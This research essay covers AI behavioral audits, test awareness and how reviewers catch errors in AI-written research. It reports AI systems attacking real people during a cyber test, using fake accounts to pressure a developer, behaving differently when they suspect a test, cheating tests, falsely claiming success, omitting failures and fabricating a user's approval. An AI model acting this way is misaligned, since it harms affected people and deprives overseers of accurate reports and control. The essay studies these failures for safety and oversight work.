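A planted flaw usually comes from a short burst of training on one subject. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, so the flaw may be easier to find than one that develops over a model's whole training. The people who plant a flaw can also describe it in a sentence, while a natural flaw may not have a name yet.

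A naturally occurring flaw in Claude Mythos 5 was discovered in July 2026, when AISI was testing the model's hacking skills. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

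*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Few people would have thought to write a Petri instruction for that problem. A test of the model's abilities revealed it, and only afterwards could researchers build simulations to study it. AuditBench measures how well agents find a flaw after being told that one exists, so its results are weak evidence of how many natural flaws an audit misses.

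### How Anthropic used audits in a release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, on November 9, 2026. Their system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, includes an automated behavioral audit, AISI's tests, and a study of the model's internals. Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from misalignment at "low", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed.

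That estimate had been "very low" until the summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which were real misbehavior found by accident.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking that a severe hidden flaw is very unlikely, one of which is the alignment assessment. The others concern the company's experience with earlier models and its training methods. The report separately considers whether monitoring and security would limit the harm if such a flaw existed. A good audit score therefore isn't enough to justify a release, and the company still has to decide how much weight to give the score.

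People still do three parts of the auditing work. They choose what to look for, which the team behind Petri says takes most of its time. The team gets ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. People also read transcripts to check that the auditor did what they intended, and they decide what the results mean. AI has begun to help with this last step, and the August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

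Transcripts need careful reading because a model's description of its work can be wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few runs that an automated grader correctly marked as cheating. The grader seemed wrong when peralice skimmed the runs, but the model's description of its solutions didn't match the numbers in its code. Someone who read only the description would have dismissed the warnings.

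### When a model suspects a test

An audit is supposed to show how a model behaves when it isn't being audited, but this is getting harder because some models can tell when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect tests.

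A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior, so Anthropic uses a stricter measure than awareness alone. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judging model decides whether awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

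To see why this matters, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of risky situations when it suspects nothing, and in 1% when it suspects a test. If suspicion affects a share *s* of the test conversations, the audit will measure a rate of

(1 − *s*) × 10% + *s* × 1%.

| Share of test conversations affected by suspicion | Misbehavior the audit measures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 32% (as for Opus 5) | 7.1% |
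| 43% (as for Mythos 5.2) | 6.1% |
| 96% (if every consideration of a test had an effect) | 1.4% |

The 10% and 1% are invented, and the model is equally dangerous in all four rows. A model that misbehaves 1.4% of the time everywhere would get the same score as the one in the last row, so the audit couldn't distinguish them. A better score for a successor also wouldn't show whether it had improved or had just become more likely to treat its situation as a test. In a real case, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers recreated the July incident, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains it, according to XenoSpectrum.

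Little is known about how much a model's behavior changes when it is aware of being tested. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or even in which direction. Awareness may not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

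That may explain a result that seems to conflict with theirs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test was for. It made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, but it suggests that the problem may be growing with newer models.

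The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a rewrite if one seems implausible. People also rewrote the instructions. Together, the changes cut how often Claude models expressed suspicion that they were being tested by a median of 47%. But the changes also made the temptations less obvious, so some models missed them. Some clues can't be removed, because testing how a model handles unusual power requires giving it that power.

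The 47% includes only cases where a model wrote that it suspected a test, and the absence of such a statement is becoming a less reliable sign that the model suspects nothing. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. A model that can do this could probably also recognize a test without writing that down.

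Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was simulated, since Mythos 5 wrote this while attacking real people. A clean result is weaker evidence, so companies need a way to check it against real use. OpenAI has started to track the difference between tests and real use. This comparison works for situations that come up often, such as an agent running into a warning or a restriction. It can't show how a model would behave in a rare situation where it could do catastrophic harm, because there is no record of real use to compare with the test.

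## Whether reviewers catch errors in AI-written research

When an AI agent finishes a study, people often read its account of the work instead of checking the work itself. Handing research over to agents is safe only if these accounts are honest or reviewers notice when they aren't. Researchers have measured how often AI systems misreport their work. Measuring how often reviewers notice is harder, because someone has to know where all the errors are.

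### Faking success on impossible tasks

Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that every reviewer misses, and they cite two figures from the companies' system cards. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. The two figures measure different behavior on different tasks.

For the 45%, Anthropic gave its models problems with no honest solution and counted attempts to cheat. It then repeated the test with an added instruction against cheating. The summaries *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and *Reward Hacking* give these results:

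| Model | Tried to cheat | Tried to cheat despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 tries for each. If so, the true rate behind a measured 45% could be from about 30% to 60%, and the first column doesn't show that any model is better than another. But the drop from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is too large to be just chance, so telling an agent not to cheat is worthwhile.

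The 29% comes from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.5 before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the earlier GPT-5.4 falsely claimed success on the same task in 7% of samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10%. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert behavior.

Researchers often give agents impossible tasks by accident. For example, an agent told to show that a training method works has an impossible task if the method doesn't work.

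### False reports and omissions in ordinary work

Clear-cut false reports are much rarer on ordinary tasks. Anthropic screened training episodes of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In a set of environments that earlier models had also trained in, Anthropic found such reports in 0.18% of episodes, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6. The true rates are higher, because the screening program flags only obvious cases. Even at 0.18%, 1,000 agents finishing ten tasks each per day would file 18 false reports.

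Attempts to cheat were far more common than false reports. A separate screen flagged about 20% of Mythos 5.1's episodes for looking for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials, though whether this is wrong often depends on the task. In a large group of coding environments, the model earned a reward by cheating in only about 0.06% of episodes.

A report can also mislead by leaving something out. Anthropic gave models the record of a coding job that had partly failed, for example because some tests didn't pass, and asked for a summary. Some of the requests added that the job looked great. Mythos Preview left out the important failures 27.6% of the time, and the later Opus 4.8 did so 3.7% of the time. On what appears to be the same test, Digital Applied (2026) reports 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

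In a related test, the models analyzed data with a few broken measurements, using code that mishandled them, such as by counting them as zero. Earlier models often noticed the problem and reported the wrong number anyway, which Opus 4.8 never did.

That is a big improvement, but the tests were small and artificial, and the failed coding jobs weren't the models' own work. The same system card describes five cases in which Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers. It labels two as fabrication and two as skipping an easy check. In Epoch AI's tests of real work, the later GPT-6 Astra presented its own botched runs as a key finding.

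### Four faults in AI-written papers

Systems that write whole papers can mislead in more ways. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist. They invented a puzzle in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of colored shapes, so neither system could have seen it in training. They set up situations that would expose four faults.

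*Data leakage* means that information from the test data gets into training. To test for it, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest leakage. Neither system trained on the test data. But in 5 of 20 runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, and 3 of those runs reported a score of 100%. The resulting papers didn't always mention the change of data.

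The AI Scientist favored easy benchmarks when it could see the best earlier scores on each one. In that case, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores. When Agent Laboratory was asked to choose four benchmarks from a list of 20, it took the first four about 80% of the time, however the list was ordered.

*Misusing metrics* would include reporting only the more flattering of two equally good measures. Neither system did this, but their choices of measure were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed that measure first, but reported both in 17 of 20 runs when the other came first. The AI Scientist replaced both measures with others, including some it had made up, in 16 of 40 runs.

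*Selective reporting* was the most serious fault. The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both try several versions of an experiment and pick one to develop or report. They should pick without looking at the test scores, because the version with the best score may just have been lucky. Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions and reversed their test scores, giving the best score to the version that was worst by every other measure. The AI Scientist never picked that version before the change but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

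The agents in InnovationEval did much the same thing when they reran their training and kept the lucky results. But here the developers built the fault into the system by letting the part that picks the winner see the test scores. Developers can fix that, and both systems ran on models that are now old. The faults are still useful examples because any of them can appear in a paper that reads well.

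### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues then measured how well another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the four faults as a reviewer. For each fault, it reviewed 200 projects, half of which had the fault, with instructions describing what to look for. It received either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the full logs of the work.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
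|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When the reviewer saw only the paper, it flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so its accuracy was 51%, close to chance. Seeing the logs and code as well raised its accuracy to 74%.

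The comparison partly favors the logs. Data leakage hadn't occurred naturally, so Luo and colleagues planted it by changing a project's code and logs. If they didn't change the paper too, nobody could have found the leakage by reading it. But with the logs, the reviewer also got much better at detecting the use of easy benchmarks and selective reporting, which the systems had done on their own.

A reviewer this accurate would still create a lot of work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 papers have one of these faults. With logs and code, the reviewer would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of the papers it flagged would be faulty. With the papers alone, it would catch 47 and wrongly flag about 400. A newer model would probably do better, but even with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag 45 papers.

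### Human and AI reviewers

Luo and colleagues note that, besides Sakana AI's workshop paper, a paper that an AI system wrote with human help passed review at the main ACL conference in 2025. Conference reviewers usually see only the paper, as do most AI reviewing tools, so acceptance is weak evidence that such a paper is free of these faults. The human reviewers presumably knew more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they couldn't have seen experiments that the papers left out.

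In 2025, AI models could not reliably find errors in scientific manuscripts, according to SPOT, a test cited by Luo and colleagues. AI reviewers are also easy to manipulate. Some researchers have put hidden messages to them in papers, which can work well. An agent trained to get good reviews might learn to do the same.

Mathematics is different because the error in a false proof is in its text. Earlier models often wrote convincing but wrong proofs, and Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feldman and Karbasi as an example. Logs wouldn't help a reviewer much with such a proof, but a careful reader can find the gap, and Lean would reject the faulty step. AI readers have also become good at finding errors in proofs, and they found problems in Masullo's 940-page draft within hours.

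AI reviewers are less reliable with faulty experiments. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and the model's median score was 50.5%. On 20 harder problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day, the best model OpenAI tested correctly explained only 5.8%. An AI reviewer could therefore save researchers a lot of debugging, but they couldn't assume an experiment was sound just because the reviewer had found no problems.

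Having both a person and an AI system review research helps most if they miss different errors. If each catches 70% of errors independently, together they miss 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 30%. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the flaws that human experts later raised, but that doesn't show how many flaws both missed.

A lab can roughly estimate how many errors remain by having a person and an AI review the same work separately. Suppose the person finds 20 errors and the AI finds 25, and ten of these are the same. The AI found half of the errors the person found, so it probably found about half of all errors, which would make the total about 50. Together they found 35, leaving about 15. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true number left is higher.

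Planting errors would give a better measure of how often reviewers catch them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs without warning and see whether they notice. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as it stands, but that a similar approach might be worth trying. A lab could start with the faults that Luo and colleagues planted and give the same projects to human reviewers and AI systems.

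A reviewer of either kind may also miss faults that nobody told it to look for. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to rate the seriousness of misbehavior in its agents' transcripts, and people mainly review those with the top two ratings. The monitor gave one of these ratings to 97.6% of serious cases. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind that nobody had foreseen. Fewer than half of the serious cases then got one of the top two ratings, although 95% got at least the third-highest, so the monitor usually detected a problem but often underrated its seriousness.

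AI reviewers could also be too lenient toward work by models like themselves. Anthropic had models grade identical transcripts and told them only some of the time that Claude was the author. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable favoritism, but Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient toward Claude. A lab can avoid this bias by not telling the reviewer who did the work.

### What to ask an agent for

Anyone who relies on an agent's research should ask for more than the paper. Each item in this table would expose faults that may not be visible in the paper, but each has limits.

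| Ask for | What it can expose | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| All code and data | Test examples in the training data, or a test set the agent made up | Code that works correctly but measures the wrong thing |
| Complete logs | Experiments that the paper leaves out | Anything the agent did without leaving a trace |
| A plan written before the results | Benchmarks or measures that changed along the way | A plan that was bad from the start |
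| Reruns with new random seeds | Scores that were lucky | Mistakes that happen on every run |

The agent shouldn't be able to write or edit its own logs, so software outside its control should record approvals, experiments and scores. During internal use at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 once needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A reviewer who read only the quotation would have thought the user had agreed. Anthropic found this kind of behavior in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

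The plan should state how many versions the agent will try and how it will choose between them, and a separate program should hide the test scores from the agent until it has chosen. Someone other than the agent should also do the reruns and report all of them.

Labs have reason to keep a study's records even after it passes review, because a better reviewer can later check it for errors the first may have missed. When Anthropic audited the computer-use environments in which it had trained Mythos 5.1, it found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it easy. It had checked them before training, but the older models it used couldn't find some of the ways to cheat. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of them with more computing time and better instructions.

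None of this would catch a wrong interpretation of accurately reported results. In the hypothetical flattery study, every item in the table could be in order even though the chatbot had only learned to contradict everybody. A reviewer would still have to ask what else could explain the score.
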